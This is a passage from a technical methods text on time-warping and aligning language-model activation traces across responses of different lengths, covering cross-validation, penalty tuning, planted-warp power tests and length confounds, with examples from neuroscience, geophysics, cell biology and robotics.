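R² = 1 − Σ (X[k, t, n] − X̂[k, t, n])² / Σ (X[k, t, n] − X̄[n])²

where both sums run over the tokens t of the held-out cells, X̂ is the prediction for feature n in response k, and X̄[n] is that feature's average over all responses and tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a constant equal to the average scores 0.

In the earlier spike example, the traces were pure noise, yet a template with a bump cut the error on the training data from 100 to about 93.7, an R² of 0.06. On held-out cells, the expected R² for pure noise is about −0.02, because a template averaged from 44 noise traces still has 1/44 of the variance of a single trace, and this adds to the error.

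The evidence for a warp is how much it improves R² over a template with no warp. If a probe score rises through every response, the unwarped template may already reach an R² of 0.30, so a positive R² alone does not justify warping. The candidates should therefore include alignment by position counted from the start and alignment by relative position. R² also sums errors across features, so a feature with a large variance can dominate the total. Activation features can differ in scale by orders of magnitude, so researchers should first rescale them using means and variances from the training responses.

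Flexible warps can also distort the score at the edges. If a warp could push hard-to-predict tokens past the end of the template and drop them from the sum, the score would improve because fewer tokens were being predicted. Williams and colleagues prevent this by clipping the warp, so that any time point beyond the template's edge takes the template's first or last value. Applying the same rule to responses of different lengths keeps every token in the comparison.

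### Why single tokens make a poor test set

Hiding random tokens and predicting them from the rest of the response would let every response and every feature contribute to the fit, but it would favour overfitted warps because noise carries over from one token to the next. In the earlier model of a probe score, where each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise, the two neighbours of a hidden token predict 95% of its variance. A warp flexible enough to follow the noise at tokens 99 and 101 will therefore predict token 100 well. For this reason, Williams and colleagues hold out a neuron's entire trial.

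Features that share noise also have to go into the same set, just as they do when testing a warp on a held-out feature.

### Penalties on the template and the warp

The number of free parameters is only one control on flexibility. Williams and colleagues also add penalties to the error that the fit minimizes. The first discourages a jagged template x̃:

λ Σ (x̃[t+1] − 2x̃[t] + x̃[t−1])²

The term in brackets measures how sharply the template bends at time t. The penalty is zero for a steady ramp, 2λ for a jump from 0 to 1, and 6λ for an isolated spike of height 1. A high λ suppresses noise in the template but also smooths away real jumps, so a template fitted with a high λ is poor evidence that a probe score changes gradually. A second, much weaker penalty on the size of the template mainly keeps the calculation stable.

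The penalty on the warp is the area between it and a straight line that leaves time unchanged:

μ ∫ |ω(t) − t| dt

The time axis runs from 0 to 1, so shifting a whole trial by a tenth of its length incurs a penalty of 0.1μ. As μ grows, the warps shrink towards no warping.

When responses differ in length, what counts as "no warping" depends on how researchers measure position. If they rescale every response to run from 0 to 1, the penalty favors matching tokens by relative position, so uniformly stretching a 200-token response to match a 500-token one adds no penalty. If they count tokens from the start, the same stretch is heavily penalized. The penalty also has less influence on long responses, because the error is summed over tokens while the penalty is one number per response. Dividing each response's error by its number of tokens corrects this.

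*Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data* uses a single setting to balance the complexity of the warps against the number of dimensions needed to describe the aligned data. Warping and extra dimensions can substitute for each other. For example, a burst whose timing varies from trial to trial takes several fixed patterns to describe without warping, but only one with it. A warp that improves the held-out score is therefore worth comparing with a model that has a few extra patterns and no warp.

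### Nested tuning

A piecewise linear warp often needs stronger penalties than a shift does, so using the same λ and μ for both could make the piecewise warp score worse only because its penalties were too weak. Williams and colleagues therefore tune the penalties separately for each class of warp. For each split of the data, they fit 100 models per class to the training set with randomly chosen penalties, score all 100 on the validation set, and then score only the best one on the test set. They compare the classes by their test scores.

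The separate test set matters because the best of 100 validation scores is partly due to luck. If all 100 settings were equally good and their validation scores differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score would be about 0.025 too high on average. Real settings share the same validation cells, so their scores are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it can still be larger for a class that is more sensitive to its penalties than for a rigid one. Adjusting the list of candidates after seeing the test scores and then testing again on the same cells would be equally misleading.

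Cross-validating five classes with 100 settings each on 50 splits requires 25,000 fits, which would take 139 hours if run one after another at 20 seconds each. Williams and colleagues estimate about 26 hours for the same example, which would require running about five fits at a time. They consider the full procedure unnecessary for exploring data, where a null dataset or a held-out neuron gives a quicker check.

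### How the classes did on synthetic data

Williams and colleagues tested the warp classes on simulated trials. The first simulation had a single neuron and 100 trials. Each trial contained the same pulse at a random delay, plus noise, so a shift was the correct warp. Fitted without penalties, the shift recovered an accurate template, and its delays closely followed the true ones. The linear warp's estimate was slightly worse, although it has only one more parameter per trial and includes every shift as a special case.

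An extra parameter can make a warp less accurate. Suppose 16 events, evenly spaced along a response, each give an estimate of how late the response is running, with an independent error of 40 tokens. A shift averages these estimates, so its error is 40/√16 = 10 tokens. A linear warp also estimates how the delay changes along the response. Its error is still about 10 tokens in the middle but about 20 at either end, and its average error variance is twice that of the shift. The linear warp is therefore the better choice only if the true delay typically changes by more than about 17 tokens between the middle and the ends. For warps fitted by least squares in this way, the average variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

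The calculation also means that the best class of warp depends on the amount of data. With 64 events, the threshold falls from 17 tokens to about 8. Cross-validation selects the warp that predicts best given the features available, which may be simpler than the process that produced the timing. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*, which compares models of monkey brain recordings by how well they predict held-out neurons, includes datasets of different sizes because some models need more data than others. For an alignment, researchers could repeat the selection with half of the training features. If the selected class changes from a linear warp to a shift, a preference for a shift in a small dataset is weak evidence that speed is constant.

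The third method in the first simulation was DTW with barycenter averaging. This method uses DTW to match every trace to the current average, replaces each point of the average with the mean of the values matched to it, and repeats. It produced a noisy template and needlessly complicated warps. Each trial's matching could bend at almost every time point, so it followed the noise, which then entered the template used in the next round. Williams and colleagues note that this method can work very well when noise is low and the timing differences are complex. Their test had high noise and simple timing differences, with only one signal to guide each warp. It also used DTW without penalties, so the result is little evidence of how DTW would perform with a narrow band or with many features sharing each warp.

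Another group of neuroscientists had more success with DTW in recordings from monkey premotor cortex. They assumed that neurons involved in planning share a time course that is not tied exactly to the movement, and they combined DTW with a standard model of how neurons spike. Adding the warp considerably improved predictions of neural activity. The shared timing and the spiking model constrained DTW much more than the simulation with one neuron did.

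The second simulation tested nested tuning. It had five neurons, 75 trials and 150 time points, and the true warps were piecewise linear with one knot. Shifts and linear warps recovered the spike patterns only partly. Over 40 random splits, the procedure identified the one-knot warp as the best. A two-knot warp performed almost as well and did not overfit much, so an unneeded parameter does not always harm performance much when the penalties are well tuned.

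The one-knot model reached an average R² of 0.113 on the test cells. Even the model that had generated the data reached only about 0.131, because individual spikes are largely random, so the fitted model captured 86% of what any model could. This ceiling is unknown for real data, where an R² of 0.113 could mean an excellent fit or a bad one. Differences in R² between warp classes on the same cells are easier to interpret. The candidates in the simulation also included the true class, which may not be the case for a language model. In the animal recordings, no class more complex than a linear warp brought a substantial improvement.

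### How the gain grows with the permitted shift

Geophysicists check flexibility more simply, by loosening the limit on the warp and seeing how the result changes. In seismic surveys, loose ground near the surface delays some recordings more than others. Geophysicists correct for this by shifting each trace to match a reference trace, then averaging the shifted traces. This can turn noise into a copy of the reference, much as in the Einstein example. *Distinguishing noise alignment from signal alignment in statics calculations* (Ursenbach, 2000) simulated traces of pure noise, pure signal and mixtures of the two, and varied the largest shift allowed.

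One of the most useful measures was the relative shift, the average size of the fitted shifts divided by half the largest shift allowed. If the alignment fits noise, the best shift can fall anywhere in the allowed range, so the relative shift stays near 1 however wide the range is. If it fits a signal, the shifts stop growing once the range covers the true delays, so the relative shift falls towards 0 as the range widens further.

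The same measure works for activation traces. The table compares two calculated cases, in which we align many long traces to a spike and allow shifts of up to r tokens either way. In one case, the traces are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, each trace also contains a one-token burst of height 6, shifted at random by up to 10 tokens either way.

| Largest shift r | Peak of average, noise | Relative shift, noise | Peak of average, burst | Relative shift, burst |
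|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |

At r = 10 the relative shift is the same for noise and for the burst, and only a wider range distinguishes them. As the range widens, the peak for noise keeps rising slowly, while the peak for the burst levels off once the range includes all the true delays. Reporting only one limit on the shift would miss both trends.

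Mixtures of signal and noise were harder to classify. Ursenbach's traces behaved almost like pure noise when they contained three times as much noise as signal. They behaved like signal when they contained twice as much signal as noise, although the correlation between the average and the reference dropped slightly at the largest shifts. When the amounts were equal, comparing long windows of each trace aligned the signal, while comparing short ones tended to align noise. Ursenbach warns that a relative shift somewhat below 1 is not enough to establish a signal, and that the trend in relative shift matters more. That trend was the best way to confirm a signal, and the correlation was the best way to detect that noise was being aligned.

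For other kinds of warp, researchers can widen the DTW band or lower μ. Plotting the held-out R² alongside the training fit also helps. If the training fit keeps improving as the warp becomes more flexible but the held-out R² falls, the extra flexibility is fitting noise.

### When allowing shifts cannot help

In some comparisons, the warp should have no flexibility. *From Points to Trajectories* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to match recordings of one physical event from different sensors, such as the sound and the vibration of a probe sliding over a surface. The difficult case is a "twin event", where a robot repeats the same stroke on the same texture. The two strokes follow the same general course and differ only in small fluctuations, such as a brief slip.

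Suppose the sound and vibration of a single stroke correlate best with no time shift, at 0.5. The sound of that stroke and the vibration of its twin correlate at 0.3 with no shift and at 0.4 when one is shifted by 40 milliseconds. If each pair is scored at its best shift, the true pair stays at 0.5 and the mismatched pair rises to 0.4, so the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for long recordings, searching over a finite set of shifts that includes zero can never widen the gap and may narrow it, as long as true pairs agree best with no shift.

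The proof covers only shifts, but in the experiment accuracy fell further with a more flexible warp. Comparing robot strokes over 118 textures at the same instants ranked the true match above its twin 81.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Allowing the best shift of up to 160 milliseconds lowered this to 74.1%, and soft-DTW, a smoothed version of DTW, lowered it to 65.1%.

Two features of one response are also already aligned, because both have a value at every token. To find out whether two probe scores fluctuate together within a response, researchers should compare them token by token. If one feature always trails the other by a token, they can correct for this with the same shift for every response. Tokens in different responses do not correspond one to one, so the theorem does not rule out warping traces from different responses. It does give a reason to check whether a warp raises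 agreement more between traces that belong together than between traces that do not.

### Splitting language-model responses

Trials in an animal experiment are usually repetitions of one task, whereas researchers often sample several language model responses from each of many prompts. Suppose there are 60 prompts with ten responses each. If we randomly assign 73% of the 600 responses to training, almost every test response will have another response to the same prompt in the training set. The template can then reflect the wording and layout typical of responses to that prompt, and a flexible warp may score well by matching them.

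The data should therefore be split by prompt, with all ten responses to a prompt in the same set. Prompts that are nearly the same, such as maths problems that differ only in their numbers, should also go in the same set. Splitting within prompts is right only for the narrower claim that the alignment holds for new samples from prompts already in the study.

Averaging the errors within each prompt before combining them keeps a prompt with many samples, or unusually long ones, from dominating the result. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of prompts. Running 40 random splits does not change this, since they all use the same 60 prompts, so dividing the spread of the 40 scores by √40 can make the result look far too precise. One alternative is to resample whole prompts with replacement, repeat the entire procedure on each new collection, and count how often the same class of warp is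 selected. All copies of a resampled prompt have to stay on the same side of each split.

The template can also leak information if it includes the test trace. Even without warping, a trace of pure noise has a correlation of about 1/√K with an average of K such traces that includes it, which is 0.32 for ten traces and 0.13 for 60. A flexible warp increases this correlation further by matching the trace to its own contribution to the average. Subtracting the trace from the finished average does not fully solve the problem, because the other traces were aligned to a template that included it. Researchers need to refit the template without the test trace or any other response to the same prompt.

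Steps computed before the alignment can also leak information from the test prompts. If a researcher picks the most typical response from all 60 prompts as the DTW reference, the test prompts have influenced that reference. A probe trained on the test prompts may give unusually clean scores on them, and choosing the 30 features that align best across the whole dataset favours features whose noise happens to line up in the test set. Researchers should carry out these steps using only the training prompts and repeat them for every split, or do them once on separate prompts used for nothing else.

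## Testing the procedure on traces whose true alignment is known

An alignment procedure may find no variation in timing because there is none or because the procedure is too weak to detect it. Suppose a test gives a false positive in 5% of datasets without variation. If it detects real variation 90% of the time, it comes out negative in 10% of datasets with variation and 95% of those without, so a negative result is good evidence that timing doesn't vary. If it detects real variation only 20% of the time, the two figures are 80% and 95%, and a negative result is only very weak evidence.

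A test's power is the proportion of real effects it detects, and it depends on the size of the effect. A procedure that always finds delays of 60 tokens may miss delays of 10, so researchers need to measure power using delays about the same size as the ones they expect.

### Planting a warp

Researchers can measure power by planting known warps in artificial traces and checking whether the procedure recovers them:

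1. Take a smooth time course for each feature from real responses.
2. Apply a different known warp to that course for each artificial response, using the lengths of real responses.
3. Add fresh noise to each response, with realistic correlations between neighbouring tokens and between features.
4. Run the whole procedure, including the choice of warp class and the comparison with null traces.
5. Compare the fitted warps with the planted ones, then repeat with other noise levels, lengths and sizes of warp.

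Each test trace needs its own newly generated noise. If researchers warp copies of one real trace and realign them, the copies share the same noise, and a flexible warp can match them perfectly even if the trace is nothing but noise. Delaying a real trace by 20 tokens and checking that its fitted shift grows by 20 has the same flaw, because a shift fitted to noise will also grow by 20.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Removing nonlinear misalignment in neuronal spike trains using the Fisher-Rao registration framework*, measure the error of the fitted warps ω̂ against the true warps ω over K trials as

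√( (1/K) Σ ∫ (ω_k(t) − ω̂_k(t))² dt )

with time running from 0 to 1. They prefer this to R² where the true warps are available, since a model can reproduce the data well with a meaningless alignment. In their simulation of 50 neurons, they fitted templates to 30 trials and measured the error on ten more. Their own method, which lets the warp take any increasing shape, had an error of 0.040. The three best piecewise linear models had errors of 0.043 to 0.055. In a 400-token response, 0.040 is 16 tokens and 0.043 is 17, so the best piecewise model was only about one token worse. The planted warps were also curved, which favoured the method without straight segments.

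Researchers should remove any offset shared by all the fitted shifts before computing this error. If the fitted template is five tokens early, every fitted shift will be off by five tokens even though the traces line up perfectly with each other.

The next table shows a calculated example of how noise and length affect recovery. Each trace is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a one-token burst. The procedure aligns the trace's largest value to a spike, so it finds the correct shift only if the burst token has the largest value.

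| Height of burst | Correct shifts, 100 tokens | Correct shifts, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 17% |
| 3 | 68% | 49% |
| 4 | 91% | 82% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

Longer traces are harder to align correctly because they contain more noise values that might exceed the burst. For a burst of height 3 in 100 tokens, the root-mean-square error is about 16 tokens if shifts wrap around. That figure alone is misleading because two thirds of the shifts are exactly right and the rest land on random tokens, so it is better to plot all the errors.

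A test can reliably detect that responses contain a burst even when the alignment procedure often misplaces the burst in individual traces. In the same example, the average of the aligned traces peaks at about 3.2, compared with 2.5 for pure noise, and a test on only 20 traces would nearly always detect the difference. Researchers could correctly conclude that the responses contain a burst, but a third of the delays they reported for individual responses would be wrong.

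To measure the false-positive rate, researchers generate artificial datasets without the structure they are testing for and count how often the procedure still reports it. With 200 datasets, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a true rate of 5% and about 3 points for a power of 80%. If the procedure compares each dataset with 99 null datasets, each combination of noise level and trace length takes 20,000 fits. At 20 seconds per fit, that is about 111 hours, so it makes sense to start with the combination closest to the real data.

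### Known correspondences in language-model responses

Artificial traces are only as realistic as their noise, so real activations with known correspondences would also help. Researchers control the text that a language model processes, which suggests several ways to get such activations. The tests here are proposals based on studies that had other aims.

The simplest way to make two traces with a known alignment is to insert filler, for example 50 dots after token 100 of a response, and run the text through the model again. Token 120 of the original then corresponds to token 170 of the new version, and the dots have no counterpart. Only the later tokens test the alignment, because the activations at the first 100 are the same in both versions.

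However, filler can change what the model computes. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations. Intermediate results that appeared in the activations at the answer position without filler were spread over the filler tokens when it was added. Copying the model's stored state at those tokens from one problem to another changed the answer in 35% of cases, so the model was using what it had computed there.

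An internal event may therefore move into the filler, and the correspondence in the text would then be wrong for a feature that tracks it. The effect depends on the model and on where the filler is placed. Filler before the question did not help, and Qwen 3 480B did not improve at addition. Researchers could keep only the insertions that leave later activations nearly unchanged, but those are also the easiest cases to align.

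A second source is the same solution written at different lengths. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) represented each solution as a graph of calculations, such as 12 + 8 = 20, had models rewrite it concisely and verbosely, and checked that both versions kept the same reasoning. For an alignment test, each calculation would be a landmark. If 12 + 8 = 20 ends at token 40 in the concise version and token 95 in the verbose one, the warp should match those tokens.

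The rewrites differ from what the model would write itself. In a pilot, a standard method for checking proposed text against a model's own predictions rejected the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites. Wang and Reid's other experiment avoided this by sampling many solutions to each question and pairing ones that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Longer solutions may include checks that the shorter ones lack, and annotators would have to mark these as having no counterpart. Independent calculations can also appear in a different order in the two solutions, which no order-preserving warp can match, so the test should use only pairs with the same written order.

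Speech is a third source of traces whose true alignment can be known. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave speech-capable language models the same questions as audio and as text, and used DTW to match the hidden states. Software that locates words in a recording could give the true time of each word, and researchers could then measure how far DTW's match is from that time. This would test DTW only on prompts, where the speaker sets the pace, and DTW might do worse on the model's own reasoning.

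### Traces that share only part of their course

One response may solve a problem and stop, while another also checks the answer. Ordinary DTW matches every token, so it will match the check to some part of the shorter response. For example, when it aligns (0, 1, 0) with (0, 1, 5, 1, 0), it matches the 5 to the 1, the closest value, for a total squared difference of 16. An algorithm that can skip a token for a penalty of g will skip the 5 whenever g is below 16.

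If g is too low, the algorithm also discards true partners. Suppose both traces have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and their tokens correspond one to one. Leaving two partners unmatched adds a penalty of 2g, so a g of 0.5 would discard about half of the true pairs, while a g of 8 would discard about 0.5%.

Biologists have the same problem when they compare how cells develop. They measure the activity of many genes in single cells, then order the cells by similarity to reconstruct the course of development. They then align the courses from two conditions, such as normal cells and cells with a disabled gene. cellAlign, an early program for this, uses DTW.

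Two newer programs can leave points unmatched. *TrAGEDy* (Laidlaw, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the start and end of the shared part, runs DTW between them, and then removes poor matches. The program counts a match as poor if its dissimilarity is closer to the average for pairs off the path than to the average for pairs on it. *Gene-level alignment of single-cell trajectories* (Sumanaweera, Suo and colleagues, 2024) presents Genes2Genes, which aligns each gene separately and chooses between matches and gaps in a single calculation.

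Laidlaw and colleagues compared all three programs on three pairs of simulated datasets.

| Simulated pair | TrAGEDy | cellAlign | Genes2Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process stops early | Correct | Wrong end point | Matched from start to end |
| Same start and end, different middle | Correct | Failed to leave the middle unmatched | Matched from start to end |
| Unrelated processes | Found a path | Found a path | Correctly found no match |

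TrAGEDy warns users when the typical dissimilarity along its path is high, but they must decide whether the match is real. These results can't show how often each program fails because they include only one pair of each kind.

Sumanaweera and colleagues ran a larger test, with 500 simulated pairs of single-gene traces for each of seven patterns. The traces in a pair either matched throughout, or diverged or converged about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way along. The researchers ran TrAGEDy with and without the minimum dissimilarity score in its pruning step. The table shows the percentage of alignments that were correct.

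| Pattern | Genes2Genes | TrAGEDy, using the minimum | TrAGEDy, ignoring the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match throughout | 99 | 66 | 68 |
| Diverge early | 99 | 29 | 5 |
| Diverge midway | 100 | 96 | 88 |
| Diverge late | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Converge early | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| Converge midway | 98 | 96 | 88 |
| Converge late | 99 | 88 | 6 |

cellAlign could not represent divergence or convergence at all.

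Each paper's tests favour its own program. Sumanaweera and colleagues tuned the default settings of Genes2Genes on the same 3,500 pairs they used to test it, and they kept diverging and converging pairs only if their patterns were clear. They also tested TrAGEDy on one gene at a time, although it normally compares the ranking of many genes, which is impossible with one. When they combined the genes, both programs described all seven patterns correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whole sets of genes, and suggest that Genes2Genes may have failed because it combines separate alignments. Genes2Genes was accurate on single genes and TrAGEDy succeeded with many, so these results are weak evidence of how Genes2Genes would handle hundreds of sparse-autoencoder latents or how TrAGEDy would handle one probe score.

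Sumanaweera and colleagues repeated the test on unrelated processes, and again Genes2Genes found no match while TrAGEDy found some. If it is unclear whether two groups of responses share anything, researchers should use a method that can return no match.

The best model for testing activations is an experiment by Sumanaweera and colleagues, who planted differences in real data. They randomly divided 1,845 cells from developing mouse pancreas into two groups, so that the groups should match throughout. They then deleted or altered the early part of one group, in steps of 2% of the time axis. Both programs detected larger differences as the planted ones grew, but when a deletion exceeded 20%, the gap they found was too short. Gene activity changed little between 20% and 40% of the way through, so the programs stretched the remaining cells over the missing section instead of leaving a gap. An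 alignment program could miss a deleted passage in the same way where a probe score stays flat for 50 tokens.

For language models, researchers could insert part of an unrelated response's trace into one of two matching traces. They would then report how many inserted tokens the procedure matched by mistake and how many original tokens it failed to match.

### Separating timing from height

Even when a procedure does well on planted warps, its results depend on what it treats as timing. Suppose two probe scores both rise by 0.001 per token, but one starts at 0.20 and the other at 0.25. The second response could be 50 tokens ahead, or its score could be 0.05 higher throughout. The traces fit both descriptions equally well. Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) make this point with parallel lines in *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*. They use "amplitude variation" for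 differences in height and "phase variation" for differences in timing. Weather records are ambiguous in the same way, since a cold April could mean that spring came late or that the whole year was cold.

A peak does not remove the ambiguity. For a small delay s,

x(t − s) ≈ x(t) − s·x′(t)

where x′ is the slope. A slightly late peak therefore looks like a peak on time with a lower left side and a higher right side. If responses differ in height in this way, a fitted shift will report delays that never happened.

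Flexible warping can also change the timing of curves that differ only in height. Marron and colleagues aligned two bell curves that peaked at the same time but had different heights, so neither needed warping. A flexible warp reduced the squared error from 0.500 to 0.024 by squeezing the part of one curve that was too tall into a narrow spike. Alignment by shifting alone correctly left the curves unchanged. Marron and colleagues recommend distance measures that stay the same when both curves undergo the same warp. The Fisher–Rao distance, which Xu and colleagues use, has this property. It compares the square roots of the curves' slopes, keeping their signs.

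Even with a better distance, the data may not determine how to split the variation between timing and height. In *Functional Registration and Local Variations*, Chakraborty and Panaretos (2017) proved that the data do determine the split if, before warping, every trace is the same curve multiplied by a number of its own. Their only assumptions about the warps are that they are increasing and average to no warping. Under these assumptions, the data can fail to determine the split as soon as the traces combine two curves in varying proportions.

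In one counterexample, each trace is a straight line with a random slope. Half of the traces are warped by (3t + t²)/4 and half by (5t − t²)/4, which average to t. The result is a mixture of curves that bend in opposite directions. A process that produces the two shapes without warping would generate exactly the same data, so no number of traces can show which explanation is right.

Alignment methods rely on assumptions to separate differences in timing from differences in amplitude. *Registration for Incomplete Non-Gaussian Functional Data* (2021) describes this separation as ill-posed in most realistic settings, and recommends prior assumptions, penalties or limits on flexibility to get a single answer. That answer may still be wrong. Chakraborty and Panaretos show that the ambiguity can persist even when the warps have to be smooth.

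Artificial traces can show how a procedure divides variation between timing and height. Researchers can vary only the timing in one set of traces and only the height in another. If the procedure reports delays with a standard deviation of 12 tokens when only height varies, a standard deviation of 15 tokens in real responses is weak evidence that their timing varies. The artificial traces should include changes in shape, such as a second peak of varying size. If their heights differ only by a scaling factor, the test covers only the one case in which timing and height can certainly be separated.

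## Comparing the conclusion across alignment schemes

Two alignment schemes can give opposite trends from the same responses. Suppose ten responses of 100 tokens have a probe score of 0.2 at every token, and ten responses of 300 tokens have a score of 0.6 at every token.

| Scheme | Average score | Responses in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the start | 0.4 for the first 100 tokens, then 0.6 | 20, then 10 |
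| Count from the end | 0.6 until the last 100 tokens, then 0.4 | 10, then 20 |
| Relative position | 0.4 throughout | 20 throughout |

Although the score never changes within any response, the average score rises when researchers align responses at the start, falls when they align them at the end, and stays level when they align them by relative position.

### Changes in which responses contribute

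The jump at token 100 comes entirely from the short responses dropping out of the average. Error bars would not show this. The standard error is about 0.05 up to token 100 and zero afterwards, because the ten remaining responses all have the same score.

Real responses usually have more than two lengths, so they drop out gradually and the average changes gradually instead of jumping. Suppose lengths are spread evenly from 100 to 300 tokens, and each response has a constant score proportional to its length, from 0.2 for the shortest to 0.6 for the longest. With responses aligned at their first token, the average is 0.4 up to token 100 and then rises linearly to 0.6 at token 300, which looks just like a gradual change inside the model.

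Researchers can check for this problem by plotting the number of contributing responses beneath the average. If the average starts to change where that number starts to fall, dropout is a likely cause. They can also plot a separate average for each group of responses with similar lengths, which in the first example gives flat lines at 0.2 and 0.6. A third option is to average the change from each token to the next, using only responses that contain both tokens. In both examples the average change is zero everywhere, although past token 100 it describes only the longer responses.

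*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) divides token positions, counted from the start, into 20 bins and averages the log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens in each. The average rises steadily, which the paper attributes to the model becoming more confident as a response goes on. But the later bins contain only longer responses, which the paper also finds have higher log-probabilities overall. If theirs are higher from the first token, the average would rise as shorter responses end, even if log-probabilities stayed flat within each response. A rise among responses of similar length would be better evidence of growing confidence.

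The responses that remain at later positions can also differ in kind from those that have ended. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) had a model continue from successive points in a chain of reasoning, and recorded a point whenever the continuation gave a readable answer. Traces reached the maximum of nine points for 52% of chains cut off by a token limit but only 3% of complete chains, because the model has nothing to add to a complete chain. An average at the ninth point would therefore come mostly from truncated chains.

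Relative position avoids dropout only if every response has a value at every position. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, studied hidden states at the ends of written reasoning steps. They object to matching steps by number, since step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and do the main calculation in another. Instead, they assign step j of a solution with L steps to the phase

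b = 1 + round( (j − 1)(K − 1) / (L − 1) )

where K is the most common number of steps. With K = 5, a three-step solution fills phases 1, 3 and 5 and skips phases 2 and 4. If three-step solutions always score 0.2 and equally many five-step solutions always score 0.6, the average zigzags between 0.4 and 0.6. Matching by phase doesn't guarantee matching content either. *ERPO* (2026), which compares tokens at similar relative positions, gives the same warning about its own method.

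The result also depends on how researchers average within a bin. In the opening example, each tenth of a long response contains 30 tokens and each tenth of a short one contains 10. Pooling all the tokens in a bin gives each long response three times the weight of a short one, so the average is 0.5 in every bin instead of 0.4. Averaging within each response first gives all responses equal weight.

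A simple way to match responses on length is to divide them into thirds, from shortest to longest. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for two models answering 50 maths problems and recomputed its score for hidden reasoning in each third. The score was positive in all six groups and statistically significant in five. Each group had only 16 or 17 problems, so the one non-significant result is weak evidence of an exception. Scores were higher in every group without a further adjustment for length, which suggests that dividing into thirds did not fully remove the effect of length.

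### Correcting a statistic for length

When a study reduces each response to one number, researchers can correct that number for length by regression. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, applied this to the path that hidden states follow during a response. They recorded the state every ten tokens and defined directness as

D = (distance from the first state to the last) / (total distance travelled)

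A path that runs straight has a directness of 1, and one that returns to its starting point has a directness of 0.

Longer paths tend to be less direct even if the model generates them in the same way. A random walk of N equal steps ends about √N steps from its start, so its directness is about 1/√N, or 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. Harder problems usually lead to longer responses, so their paths will appear less direct for this reason alone.

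Gjølbye and colleagues used 500 problems in each of three domains: competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). They estimated the difficulty of each problem from the success rates of 32 models. They then compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. For each model and layer they fitted

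D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

where N is the number of tokens and D is averaged over several runs of a problem. The residual ε measures how much more direct a path is than the regression predicts from its length. Their main result is the rank correlation between this residual and difficulty.

For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. The table gives the corrected medians for all three domains.

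| Domain | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal in all three domains, but in mathematics the correlation mostly disappeared. The two kinds of model differed clearly only in programming.

They also tried three other corrections: regressing on 1/√N, regressing log D on log N, and comparing problems within bins of similar length. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models in programming appeared under all of them, though its size varied. Finer results depended on the correction. Rank agreement with the original correction was 0.96 for 1/√N, −0.003 for the log-log version and −0.62 for the bins. The negative value means that results that were high under the original correction tended to be low under the bins.

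A second measure, of how unevenly the path bends, had better rank agreement, at 0.96, 0.95 and 0.50. But its median for reasoning models in programming ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections, which the rank agreement alone would not show.

Such differences arise partly because a regression removes only the relationship it assumes. For example, five paths of N = 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps could each have a directness of 1/√N. Regressing directness on log N would leave residuals of about +0.007, −0.004, −0.006, −0.002 and +0.006. Length still determines these residuals completely, yet their rank correlation with length is only −0.1. Gjølbye and colleagues checked their residuals with a rank correlation and found little remaining dependence for directness. That check can miss a U-shaped pattern like the one in this example, so researchers should also plot the residuals.

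Correcting for length can also create a correlation between difficulty and directness. Suppose length is the sum of a problem's difficulty and the model's wandering, which vary equally and are unrelated, so the model wanders no less on harder problems. If two responses have the same length, the one to the harder problem must have wandered less, so its path will be more direct. If directness falls by one unit for each unit of wandering and by one unit for each unit of length, its correlation with difficulty is −0.45 before correction and +0.71 after.

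This does not show that the programming result arose in the same way. Gjølbye and colleagues compared it with a null in which they shuffled the difficulties, and the real correlations were well outside the range that shuffling usually produced. But the shuffle also breaks the link between difficulty and length, so it can't rule out this explanation. A useful further test would be to measure directness over the first 500 tokens of every response that has at least 500. All the paths would then have the same number of steps and need no correction.

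Every version of this correction adjusts a summary of each response without determining which token in one response corresponds to which token in another. Researchers who claim that a difference arises at a particular stage therefore still need an alignment.

### Comparisons from robotics

Robotics researchers have compared alignment schemes on the same data more directly. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a score meant to predict, without running the robot, how well a robot-control model will perform. The score is high if situations that the model represents similarly also involve similar arm movements. The researchers compared the movements first with DTW and then instant by instant.

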